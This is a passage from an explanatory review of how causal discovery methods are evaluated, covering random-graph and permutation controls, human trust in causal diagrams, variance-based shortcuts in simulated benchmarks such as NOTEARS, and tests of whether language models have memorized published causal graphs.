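### Ten shared edges out of thirty

The health data describe 3,145 Danish men. In an earlier study, Petersen and three colleagues looked for possible causes of depression and heart disease among 22 variables. They used an algorithm called temporal PC, which infers edges from conditional independences and accounts for the variables' time order. Two experts drew their own graph of the same variables from existing studies and their knowledge of the field. The researchers set the algorithm to produce 30 edges, as many as the experts had drawn.

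The 22 variables form 231 pairs, which divide as follows:

| | Experts draw an edge | Experts draw no edge |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm draws an edge | 10 | 20 |
| Algorithm draws no edge | 20 | 181 |

If the experts are right, the algorithm's precision and recall are both 10/30, or 0.33. The experts' graph connects only 13% of the pairs, so a random graph with 30 edges would share about 3.9 edges with it on average (30 × 30 / 231). About 96% of random graphs would share between one and seven. The probability of sharing ten or more is 0.002, and Petersen concludes that the algorithm did significantly better than guessing. A precision of 0.33 is therefore informative here, unlike the 0.86 for the dense five-variable graph in the first example.

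The choice of measure can also make the result look better than it is. The two graphs agree on 191 of the 231 pairs, or 83%, but random graphs would agree on about 77%, because most pairs have no edge in either graph.

The two graphs never conflict on the direction of the ten shared edges, though the algorithm left one of them undirected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both the algorithm and the experts had information about which variables came earlier in life, and that alone could settle many of the directions.

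An algorithm can match the experts better than chance even if the experts are wrong. Petersen assumes for the comparison that the experts' graph is correct, but the calculation doesn't depend on this. Swapping T and E in the formula leaves the probability unchanged, so treating the algorithm's graph as the truth and the experts' graph as the guess would also give 0.002. The test shows that the two graphs are related, but they could be related because they share a mistake. Suppose childhood poverty leads to both smoking and depression, and most data sets don't record it. The algorithm would then find an association between smoking and depression that the recorded variables don't explain, and draw an edge between them. The studies that the experts relied on might contain the same error.

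Even if the experts are entirely right, 20 of the algorithm's 30 edges are wrong. Random placement is also easy to beat, and Petersen acknowledges that this null hypothesis is "very crude". A program that connected the 30 most strongly correlated pairs would probably beat it too, although it could not distinguish causes from correlations. The p-value of 0.002 rules out wrong graphs that are unrelated to the data, but it does little to rule out wrong graphs that fit the data, which is harder.

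### Random graphs as a routine control

The simple formula no longer applies when direction matters, because each arrow restricts where later ones can point without forming a loop. Petersen uses a simulation instead. For each data set, it draws a random graph with about as many edges as the algorithm typically finds, scores it in the same way as the algorithm's graph, and records how often the random graph does at least as well.

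She tried this on PC, the standard algorithm that temporal PC extends, using simulated data with ten variables and 400 records. One of the measures is structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into the other.

| True graph | Measure | PC (average) | Random graph (average) | Random graph at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 30 edges | Precision | 0.85 | 0.66 | 12% |
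| Dense, 30 edges | Hamming distance | 27.3 | 31.2 | 20% |
| Sparse, 15 edges | Precision | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Sparse, 15 edges | Hamming distance | 10.1 | 21.3 | 0.2% |
| Sparse, 15 edges | Precision of directions | 0.90 | 0.52 | 27% |

PC's precision is about the same on the dense and sparse graphs, but it is clearly better than guessing only on the sparse ones. The last row measures whether the edges that PC placed correctly also point the right way. PC does much better than random graphs on average, but the results vary so much from graph to graph that a random graph matched it in more than a quarter of the runs. A single graph whose arrows mostly point the right way is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm can find directions.

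Another problem with Hamming distance is that it favors graphs with few edges. Petersen ran five algorithms on a well-known set of protein measurements, for which biologists have drawn a reference graph with 20 edges. The distances ranged from 22 to 35. An empty graph has a distance of 20, so it beats all five. An algorithm called NOTEARS had the smallest distance (22), followed by PC (23). But the NOTEARS graph had only 16 edges and the PC graph had 24, and random graphs with 24 edges do worse than random graphs with 16, so PC did better relative to chance (p = 0.001, against 0.05 for NOTEARS). The weakest of the five, BOSS, did no better than chance (p = 0.51).

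Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually compare it only with older ones, which doesn't show whether any of them beats guessing. Some have started to compare their algorithms with random graphs too. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, cite Petersen and give each learned graph a random counterpart with the same number of edges. On sparse graphs of ten yes-or-no variables, their method had an average distance of 2.3, against 16.9 for the random graphs, and no random graph did as well in 1,000 repetitions. For count data, a random graph did as well at most 0.7% of the time. Deng and colleagues also compare Markov equivalence classes instead of single graphs, so arrows that the data can't settle don't affect the method's score. The control rules out luck, but the data were simulated from the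 kind of model that the method assumes, so the results don't show how the method would do on a real domain.

### Shuffling the labels

Random controls of this kind need a reference graph. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a graph directly with data. A graph implies that each variable is independent of every other variable it does not influence, given its direct causes. The test checks each of these independences in the data and counts the violations.

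The count alone is hard to interpret. Statistical tests of conditional independence often indicate a dependence where there is none, and the error rate varies with the data. In some simulations by Eulig and colleagues, the tests wrongly rejected up to 20% of the independences implied by the true graph, even after the usual corrections for running many tests.

Real systems also have dependencies that a sensible graph omits. Suppose one cloud service, A, calls two others, B and C. Slow responses from B or C make A slow, so an engineer would draw B→A←C, which implies that the speeds of B and C are independent. But a heavy load on the whole cluster slows both, and B may be so slow that A skips its call to C, which then speeds up.

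To find out how many violations are too many, the test shuffles the variable names and leaves the arrows in place. A shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original, and checking them is about as error-prone. If the original graph captures something about the domain, it should have fewer violations than most of the shuffled ones.

In the gas grill example, the graph knob → gas level → flame implies that the knob and the flame are independent given the gas level. There are six ways to assign the three names to the graph's nodes. Two of them, the original and its reverse, put gas level in the middle and imply the same independence. Even with unlimited data, a third of the shuffled graphs would do as well as the original, so the test is uninformative for a graph this small.

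The test therefore produces two p-values. One is the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original, which is a third for the grill. The other is the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. With a 5% threshold, Eulig and colleagues read them as follows:

| Shuffled graphs equivalent to the original | Shuffled graphs with no more violations | Reading |
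|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | Any value | The test cannot falsify the graph |
| At most 5% | More than 5% | Falsified |
| At most 5% | At most 5% | Corroborated, but not verified |

In the middle row, "falsified" means only that the graph failed to beat most of its shuffled versions, which can also happen when there are too few data. For true graphs with ten variables and only ten records, the second p-value was above 5% on average, so many correct graphs would count as falsified.

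The researchers tried the test on three real data sets that have an accepted graph:

| Data | Variables | Records | Implied independences violated | Shuffled graphs with no more violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 853 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 398 | 50% | 3.0% |
| Response times of cloud services | 39 | 432 | 22% | 0.0% |

All three graphs pass the test. Eulig and colleagues consider this a success for the test, because a simple count of violations would have rejected graphs they regard as correct. But half of the independences implied by the car graph fail in the data, and it passes only because about 97% of its shuffled versions do worse. Either a correct graph with a few hidden common causes or a graph with several wrong arrows could produce that result.

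They also deliberately added errors to the accepted graphs to see how many it took for a graph to fail the test. On the real data, graphs failed once their Hamming distance from the accepted graph reached half the number of edges. On simulated data, with a stricter threshold of 1%, they failed at one and a half times the number of edges, which is equivalent to replacing three of every four edges. Eulig and colleagues describe "better than random" as a surprisingly high bar, but a graph with realistic errors can clear it quite easily.

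### Learned graphs and equivalent graphs

The test is harder to interpret for learned graphs because many algorithms fit their arrows to the same independences that the test checks. Eulig and colleagues therefore learned graphs from half of the protein data and tested them on the other half, repeating this 50 times for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Shuffled graphs with no more violations | Hamming distance / edges in the reference graph |
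|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 54.8% | 2.78 |
| CAM | 7.2% | 1.88 |
| LiNGAM | 3.6% | 1.06 |

Only LiNGAM passes on average. An empty graph would have a value of exactly 1 in the last column, so the LiNGAM graphs that passed were typically slightly further from the biologists' graph than an empty graph would be. Either the biologists' graph is wrong in many places or a graph can pass with most of its edges wrong, and the test does not show which.

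NOTEARS did worst here, although it had the smallest distance of the five algorithms in Petersen's comparison on the same proteins. The two studies evidently ran it very differently, since Petersen's graph had 16 edges and the distance here implies at least 34 on average. A p-value of this kind therefore applies only to the graphs that an algorithm produced with particular settings, not to other uses of the algorithm.

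Splitting the data guards against graphs that fit only the quirks of one sample, but it does not help distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, which pass or fail together apart from sampling noise. In the extreme case, A→B and B→A imply no independences, so both graphs and all their shuffled versions have zero violations in any data. The same is true of any graph with an arrow between every pair of variables. The first p-value is then 100%, which correctly indicates that the test has nothing to check. But in a larger graph that passes, one or more arrows may still be reversible without affecting the result.

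Eulig and colleagues prove that independences can identify which pairs of variables are cause and effect with no common cause. The proof assumes faithfulness and requires outside knowledge of an additional variable that affects the others and is not affected by them.

### What people accept

Human approval needs the same kind of control, but evaluations by human judges can easily leave it out.

*C²DLM* (2025) trains a language model using causal graphs that another model generates. Two people with degrees in science and engineering checked those graphs by rating the causes listed in them, using any online resources they liked. Each gave 311 ratings, with half marks for a partly correct or incomplete list. One rated 3 items as wrong and the other 11, and the average score was 93%. The evaluation included no altered graphs, so we don't know whether the same people would have scored a graph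 with some arrows reversed much lower.

*Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) had experts check learned graphs with 46 variables. Graphs that large were too hard to draw from scratch, so the experts saw three random pieces of each graph, with 15 variables each, and marked any edge they disagreed with or thought was missing. Three such pieces contain at most 30% of the pairs in the full graph. Edges are also accepted by default, and an expert who is unsure about one will probably leave it unmarked.

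The closest experimental evidence comes from Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*. They used the scientific literature to draw small causal diagrams of eight everyday and scientific topics, such as why hair turns gray. They used a pilot survey to find which causes people mention most and least often. They then showed 150 US residents some diagrams in full, some without the most-mentioned cause (aging, for gray hair) and some without the least-mentioned one (illness). Participants rated each diagram from 0 to 6.

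| Diagram | Trust | Fit with what the person already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Least-mentioned cause missing | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Most-mentioned cause missing | 3.95 | 4.01 |

People trusted a diagram more when it left out a real cause they hadn't expected, a statistically significant difference. Trust followed familiarity more closely than completeness. Even when a diagram lacked its best-known cause, people rated their trust in it at almost 4 out of 6. When Kleinberg and colleagues asked why that cause was missing, only 29% of answers said the diagram's author didn't know about it. About as many said the topic was complex.

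These participants were not experts, and every arrow they saw had support in the literature, so the experiment shows how people react to missing causes but not whether they notice false ones. In *Belief Miner*, Salim, Hoque and Mueller (2024) had 101 online workers draw small causal networks about climate change and compared these with networks from climate experts. Many workers overestimated the influence of certain factors, but those with flawed networks reported less confidence in them. Their lower confidence is mildly encouraging, though drawing a graph takes more thought than approving one already on the screen.

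A direct test would give expert judges several versions of one learned graph without telling them which is which. One version would have shuffled labels, and another would have a few arrows reversed in a way that keeps it Markov equivalent to the original. Experts would probably reject the shuffled version almost every time, which would make their approval of the original look like strong evidence. The reversed version is a harder and more useful control because it can't be distinguished from the original using the data, so the judges would have to rely on their own knowledge.

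## Simulated benchmarks: causal order recovered from the scale of the data

In a simulation the true graph is known, whereas experts can be wrong about a real domain. Researchers draw a random graph, write an equation for each variable, generate data from the equations and give an algorithm only the data. In 2018, an algorithm called NOTEARS often came close to recovering the original graph, with every arrow pointing the right way. Three years later, other researchers showed that a program could match it using little more than the scale of the numbers in each column, so recovering the graph may not show that an algorithm can identify causes.

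### From a search to an equation

Earlier algorithms typically changed a graph one arrow at a time and checked for loops as they went. This is slow because the number of loop-free graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) replaced the check with a smooth equation, so a standard numerical optimizer could adjust all the arrows at once.

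They represent the graph as a table of weights W. The entry for i and j is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and zero means no arrow. With n records of d variables in a table X, the algorithm looks for weights that minimize

F(W) = (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its direct causes in the graph, and the second penalizes arrows. The function h measures loops. W∘W contains the squared weights, and its matrix exponential adds up all the routes through the graph, counting long routes less. The trace (tr) includes only the routes that end where they began. In a graph without loops, these are just the d trivial routes of length zero, so the trace is d and h is 0.

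With two variables, an arrow of weight a from A to B and an arrow of weight b from B to A, h equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. h is about 1.09 when both weights are 1 and 0.01 when one of them falls to 0.1. The optimizer can therefore reduce h gradually by weakening one of the two arrows. At the end, the program deletes any arrow whose weight is below 0.3 in absolute value. Zheng and colleagues wrote the program in about 50 lines of Python.

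"DAGs with NO TEARS" tested its method, NOTEARS, on random graphs of 10 to 100 variables, with positive or negative weights between 0.5 and 2 in size and three kinds of noise. The best older method, a greedy search called FGS, was competitive on sparse graphs but much worse on denser ones. With 1,000 records, the weights that NOTEARS learned for 20-variable graphs looked almost the same as the true ones. This was surprising because the optimizer guarantees only a solution that small changes cannot improve.

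Many researchers built on the idea. DYNOTEARS, the method without priors in the NeSy-Edge comparison, extends it to time series. GOLEM, which Ng, Ghassami and Zhang published in 2020, turns the ban on loops into a penalty and replaces squared error with a likelihood for Gaussian noise. Its GOLEM-EV version assumes that all variables have the same noise variance, while GOLEM-NV allows the variances to differ.

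The 2018 paper also tested NOTEARS on the protein measurements from the previous section. NOTEARS only tied with FGS, and an empty graph would have been slightly closer to the biologists' graph than either method's output.

### An arrow that reverses with the units

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, explain the success on simulated data with a case of two variables. Suppose that A causes B, with B = wA + noise. A graph that gives a variable no causes can predict it only by its average, so the error for that variable is its whole variance. If r is the correlation between A and B, the total errors are:

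- error of A→B = Var(A) + (1 − r²) Var(B)
- error of B→A = Var(B) + (1 − r²) Var(A)

The second minus the first is r² × (Var(B) − Var(A)). Squared error is therefore always lower for the arrow that points to the variable with the larger variance, whichever one is the cause.

Suppose A and B are lengths in centimeters, w is 1, and A and the noise in B each have a variance of 1. Recording A in millimeters multiplies its values by 10 and its variance by 100.

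| Units | Var(A) | Var(B) | Error of A→B | Error of B→A | Arrow with smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in centimeters | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | A→B (right) |
| A in millimeters | 100 | 2 | 101 | 52 | B→A (wrong) |

The lengths are the same in both rows. Measuring every variable in the same unit doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances can be measured in the same unit, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

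In the usual simulations, the effect nearly always varies more. Each variable inherits variance from its causes, multiplied by the square of the weight, and then adds its own noise. When researchers draw weights evenly between 0.5 and 2 in size, two thirds of them are above 1 and amplify what they pass on. In a chain of five variables with every weight at 1.5 and every noise variance at 1, the variance grows like this:

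| Position in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.0 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 19.7 | 45.3 |
| Correlation with the previous variable | – | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Sorting these columns by variance gives the causal order. Reisach and colleagues measure how well this works in general with varsortability, the fraction of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one (ties count as half). A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0.5 is the value expected by chance, and 0 means the order is exactly backwards. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

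### Sorting as a rival

To measure how useful this cue is, they wrote a baseline called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then chooses each variable's causes from those before it, using a standard regression with a penalty on extra terms. It never tests whether variables are independent, and it never compares the two possible directions of a causal link.

They compared sortnregress with NOTEARS, GOLEM and several older algorithms on random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 records and ten graphs per setting. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV. They then standardized the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, which leaves all correlations and independences unchanged. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV performed far worse, and sortnregress did no better than a random ordering, as it must when all variances are equal.

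GOLEM-NV improved after standardization. Reisach and colleagues had predicted this from its equations, because its first steps on raw data favor arrows into low-variance variables, which is usually the wrong direction. In contrast, when NOTEARS has to drop one of two opposing arrows, it usually keeps the one into the higher-variance variable, because high-variance variables contribute most of its squared error. They call this account of the first steps a conjecture, but their correct prediction for GOLEM-NV is good evidence for it.

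Sorting by variance also helped when effects were nonlinear. In this test, the graph had an arrow from every variable to every other with higher variance. Its score was the structural intervention distance, the number of pairs for which the graph gave the wrong effect of an intervention. On sparse random graphs the average was 7.7, against 27.9 for a random order. On denser ones it was 25.2, against 63.1.

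Simulated time series show a similar pattern. *Composable Causality* (2026) reports that its raw simulated data had an average varsortability of 0.93 among variables at the same time step. On these data, DYNOTEARS had an F1 score of 0.99 and the sorting baseline had 0.93 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

The advantage disappeared on the real protein data. Varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and no algorithm was consistently best. Most did about as well as regression in a random order or an empty graph. Standardizing the data had only small, inconsistent effects, as one would expect if the variances contained little information about the causes.

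### What a nearly perfect score leaves open

A high score on the raw simulations shows that an algorithm can recover graphs from data of that kind. It is poor evidence that the algorithm will find causes elsewhere, because a program that only sorts the variables by variance would score about as well. Comparing the algorithm with a random graph, the control used in the Danish health data, would not have revealed this problem, since sorting by variance also beats random graphs easily. The control has to be a method that uses only the suspected cue, which here is variance.

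A graph learned from real data with a method like NOTEARS has the same weakness. A shop's records mix dollars, cups and satisfaction scores, so the relative size of their variances depends largely on the choice of units. A simple check is to change the units of a few columns and run the algorithm again. If arrows reverse, their direction came from the units, though arrows that don't reverse may still be wrong for another reason.

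Ng and colleagues replied in 2024 that the comparison is unfair to NOTEARS. According to the summary of their reply in *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024), NOTEARS does not always do well when varsortability is high, and it assumes equal noise variances, an assumption that standardization breaks. In the example above, standardizing A and B leaves A's noise variance at 1 but halves B's. The point about noise variances is fair, because when they are equal the direction can be identified from the data. But someone with real data rarely knows whether the noise variances are equal in the recorded units. The assumption also doesn't fully explain the failure, since GOLEM-NV doesn't make it and still did not recover even the Markov equivalence class from standardized data.

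Lohse and Wahl raise a different objection, that scale may carry causal information in some real systems. They measured varsortability in data from the Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus whose causes are known because people built it, and found values close to 1. River-flow data also had values far from 0.5, although the paper's abstract and introduction differ on whether they were above or below it. Using variance to infer causal order is reasonable when there is a physical reason for variance to grow from cause to effect. That reason has to come from knowledge of the system, not from a score on random graphs.

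### Cues that survive standardization

Once the problem was known, many researchers began to standardize their simulated data. This removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. Correlations between neighbors still rise from 0.83 to 0.99 along the chain (second row of the chain table), because inherited variance makes up a growing share of each variable's total variance.

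Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald tested a rule that picks the direction in which these correlations increase. A chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent, so guessing would be right half the time. With weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, the results were:

| Length of chain | Sorting by variance, raw data | Sorting by variance, standardized | Rising correlations, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 97.5% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
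| 10 variables | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |

The cue depends on the weights. With weights between 0.1 and 0.9, the last figure falls from 97% to 56%.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended this to graphs in general. They sort variables by R², the share of each variable's variance that the others can predict. R² also tends to grow along the causal order in common simulations, and changing the units doesn't affect it.

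*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) changes the simulation itself, rescaling each variable as soon as the program generates it, before it influences any other. In the five-variable chain, every variable would then have a variance of exactly 1 and every correlation between neighbors would be 0.83, so neither row of the table would reveal the chain's direction.

Even this leaves a cue in the shape of the random graphs. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable's relatives as its ancestors, itself, and all descendants of these. In the collider X→Y←Z, X and Z each have two relatives and Y has three. The paper proves that the number of relatives never falls from cause to effect, because an effect has all the relatives of its causes. A program can estimate this number for each variable by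 counting the variables that correlate with it. On graphs with one or two arrows per variable, a common choice in the literature, sorting by this count did nearly as well as FLOP, a leading current algorithm, on both standardized data and data from the 2024 scheme.

Counting relatives is more legitimate than sorting by variance, because it uses independences in the data and would work in any units. If the count rises along every arrow, no other graph is Markov equivalent to the true one. But random graphs may be unusually easy to order this way. Real-world reference graphs scored from 0.50 (the protein network) to 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 means the count is uninformative and 1 means it gives the full order.

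Kugler and colleagues show that the choice of graph can change which method does better. FLOP estimates only the equivalence class, so they had it choose the remaining directions at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, few directions remained, so FLOP still beat DirectLiNGAM, even though DirectLiNGAM is designed to find directions and the data met its assumptions. On chains of 50 variables without colliders, FLOP chose every direction at random, and DirectLiNGAM did better. They also point out that the 2024 scheme confines the effective weights to a narrower range, closer to the coincidental independences that violate faithfulness. They conjecture that every benchmark favors some methods, and want researchers to state a benchmark's settings as assumptions that a user can accept or reject.

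### The case for better simulations

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* that the solution is to simulate more carefully. A simulation can show what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment, which no real data set can. Researchers can also violate one assumption at a time and measure how much worse a method performs. Poinsot and colleagues complain that researchers seldom do this and usually test a method on data that satisfy all its assumptions.

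A simulation based on real data can be unreliable too. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a widely used program that fits a model to real records and generates new data with a chosen treatment effect. They reproduced a published error of 0.17 for a true average effect of 4.02. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. Across 100 versions of the data set, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. The ranking of the methods also changed, so almost any of them could have come first in a single run. These tests concern the size of effects, not graphs, but a graph benchmark with one seed and one set of weights has the same weakness.

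Simulation remains the main way to evaluate causal discovery in late 2026, and the same kinds of random graphs are still standard, but careful papers now check for the known cues to causal order. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) uses one of the corrected simulation schemes and reports results at several levels of R²-sortability. The toolkit in *Composable Causality* records varsortability for every data set it generates, offers standardized versions, and runs both variance sorting and random ordering by default.

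*Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) compared its algorithm, GLIDE, with sorting baselines on random graphs of 500 variables. GLIDE beat variance sorting in three of four cases, and the paper concludes that its performance is relatively independent of sortability. But an algorithm that combined the variances with other information could beat pure sorting and still depend on the variances. Running GLIDE on the same data before and after standardization would test directly for that dependence. To test for the other cues, researchers would also have to vary the weights and shape of the graphs, or score the algorithm on real interventions.

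## Language models that recall published causal graphs

A language model can draw a causal graph without seeing any data. For example, it can place sensible arrows between "smoking", "lung cancer" and "shortness of breath" from the names alone. The variables in the NOTEARS simulations' random graphs have no meaningful names, so researchers usually test language models on published graphs of real domains. Many of these graphs have been online for decades, and a model's training data may include them. If so, a close match to the published graph may show only that the model memorized it.

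### How language models contribute to a graph

The most direct way to get a causal graph from a language model is to ask it for the arrows. Asking "does A cause B?" about every pair takes 55 questions for 11 variables and 1,953 for 63. A quicker method, LLM-BFS, works outward through the graph and needs about one question per variable.

A language model can also help score graphs, as in the coffee-shop simulator. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, learn one graph from data, obtain another from a language model, and score the arrows on which the two disagree. They give the language model's judgement a weight of 0.35 and two statistical measures a combined weight of 0.65, with all three on a common scale.

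Other systems use a language model to correct or complete a graph. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Li and Russo (2026) use statistical tests to find which variables are connected and a language model to suggest the directions of those connections. They ask the model the same question five times, keep only the arrows that appear in all five answers, and let strong statistical evidence override them.

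In Li and Russo's system, as in most methods in this section, the language model receives the names and descriptions of the variables but never the data records. Anything it contributes must therefore come from its training or from those descriptions.

In 2023, Matej Zečević and three colleagues called language models "causal parrots". Text is full of causal statements, so a model can learn to repeat them correctly without being able to work out causes. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) takes up this concern by testing whether language models have memorized the graphs that researchers use to evaluate them.

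### Rebuilding a benchmark from its name

They gave models such as GPT-4 the name of a benchmark and part of its contents, and asked for the rest. In one task the model had to name the missing variables. In another it received all the variables and had to list the missing edges. In a third it saw a fragment of the graph and had to supply both. The fragment could be anything from nothing at all to three quarters of the graph. These are the F1 scores when the model saw no part of what it had to supply:

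| Benchmark | Variables, from the name alone | Edges, from the name and all variables | Edges, from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The middle column is the weakest evidence of memory. Asia is a small network about lung disease, and anyone with some medical knowledge could connect its variables correctly if given the list. But they could not work out from medical knowledge which 37 variables are in Alarm, a patient-monitoring network. The last column is also hard to explain without memory, at least for Cancer and Earthquake. For Asia, the model produced no correct edges from the name alone, but it completed the graph perfectly after seeing two of the eight variables.

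The scores are noisy. For example, when the model was given half of Alarm's edges, its score on the rest fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Overall, though, the model could reproduce small, famous graphs, and for larger ones it often recalled the variables better than the edges.

Later tests on other models gave similarly uneven results. Batool and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of a data set and the title of its paper. The model listed all 11 variables of the protein network that Petersen used, but at most four for each of five other graphs. They therefore reported the protein results separately. This test covers only variable names, so a model could pass it without recalling any of the graph's arrows.

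Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, prompted a small model, GPT-5-nano, to list the edges. Its answer for the Asia network was almost perfect. The network includes an artificial variable, "either", which is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. The model left this out and drew arrows straight from each disease to its symptoms. As a result, only four of its eight arrows are in the published graph, but all eight are correct if the artificial variable is merged into the two diseases.

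For Sports, a network about football results, the model listed 15 edges, only two of which are among the 15 in the true graph. For Property, a network about property investment, the model's list and the true graph had no edges in common. For Alarm, the model returned an empty list, which is poor evidence of whether it could recall the graph, since a model can return nothing for a question it could have answered.

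### Graphs published after training

Srivastava and colleagues also collected four graphs that experts had published after the model's training data ended in 2021. In the memory tests, GPT-4 scored zero on all four when it had only the name, and zero again when it also had the full list of variables. They then compared LLM-BFS with the PC algorithm, which uses only data, and with a combination of the two:

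| Graph | Variables | Language model alone | PC alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 11 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

LLM-BFS had scored 0.93 on Asia. The scores on the new graphs can't come from verbatim recall, because nobody had published those graphs yet. But the lack of memorized answers may not explain the whole drop from 0.93, because the new graphs are also harder. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph, and they disagreed so much that the final version keeps any edge that at least two of them supported. Even a model that knew the medical literature perfectly would lose points against that graph.

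A model can score zero on a memory test and still have relevant knowledge of the graph. GPT-4 listed no correct edges when it received all 11 variables of the respiratory graph at once, yet LLM-BFS found 45% of the edges in that graph, and 90% of the edges it proposed were correct. Perhaps GPT-4 scored zero because it did not offer guesses.

In the combined method, PC cannot remove an edge that the language model proposes, even when the data indicate that the two variables are independent. Higher scores therefore show that the proposals were useful, but not that the data confirmed them.

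Such a test also becomes less reliable over time, because newer models may have been trained on the graphs. Srivastava and colleagues recommend collecting new graphs every year. Publication does not guarantee memorization, though. GPT-4 Turbo, which they describe as trained after the graphs came out, did better than GPT-4 on the Alzheimer's disease graph, slightly worse on the respiratory graph and about the same overall.

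### Evidence against memorization

*DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables. Statistical tests compare the draft with the data, and the language model determines the revisions. The researchers work for Causify AI, which develops DMCD as part of a larger product. They looked for signs of memorization in several ways and found none.

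In one test, the model had to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark paper, and it invented plausible but wrong endings. In another, it saw the variables and had to name the paper that published the graph, and it either could not say or named the wrong paper. Neither test required the model to list the graph's edges, so a model that remembered a graph but not its source would give the same results.

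A third check used a simulated chemical plant with 33 variables. When the researchers replaced all the variable descriptions with neutral labels such as X1 and X2, the F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07. KaPatel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the system relies on meaning and not memory. But the score would have fallen in either case, because without the descriptions the model had almost no clue which published graph to recall. The original score is better evidence against memorization, since a model that had memorized the graph should have scored far above 0.21.

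The most useful test changed the wording but kept the meaning. It used neutral labels and rewritten descriptions, and left out the names of the data sets. On weather-station measurements, the score was 0.79 with the new wording and 0.75 with the original. On computer-monitoring data, the score stayed high for most data sets, but for one group it fell from 0.42 to 0.33 under one method of preparing the data and from 0.61 to 0.49 under another. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on familiar phrases. A model might still recognize a benchmark from its content, but this is less likely for obscure data sets than for well-known ones such as Asia.

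In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) disguised the variable names in 26 published networks. In the Asia network, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". They averaged graphs from three language models with graphs that three algorithms had learned from simulated data. The combined graphs had a mean F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the language models and 0.66 for the algorithms.

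To check for memorization, another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how easily each disguised network could be identified, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some disguises failed. Alarm, for example, still scored 9, partly because it has 37 variables and recognizable groups of heart and breathing measurements. But the benefit of combining the two sources did not correlate significantly with these ratings (the rank correlations were 0.14 and 0.18).

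That benefit is an indirect measure, because it is the improvement over whichever source was better alone. A language model that had memorized a graph perfectly would already have a perfect score, so combining the sources could not improve it. The language models' own accuracy is more relevant, and it did not rise with recognizability either. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the paper's tables, is about −0.2. The protein network had a recognizability rating of 9 and an F1 of 0.40, while Sports had a rating of 2 and an F1 of 0.82.

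So recognizability does not explain why language models did well on some networks and badly on others. It could still have raised the score on a particular network, since the networks also differ in size and difficulty. Testing the same models on each network with both the original and the disguised names would measure this effect.

Another weakness of the disguise is that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new names and descriptions after receiving the complete benchmark, including its arrows. Some names reveal the answer, such as "vaccine_induced_coagulopathy", which includes the variable's cause. Kitson and Constantinou also had the names and descriptions rated for such hints, and again found no relation between the ratings and the benefit of combining.

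### Knowledge that comes from reading
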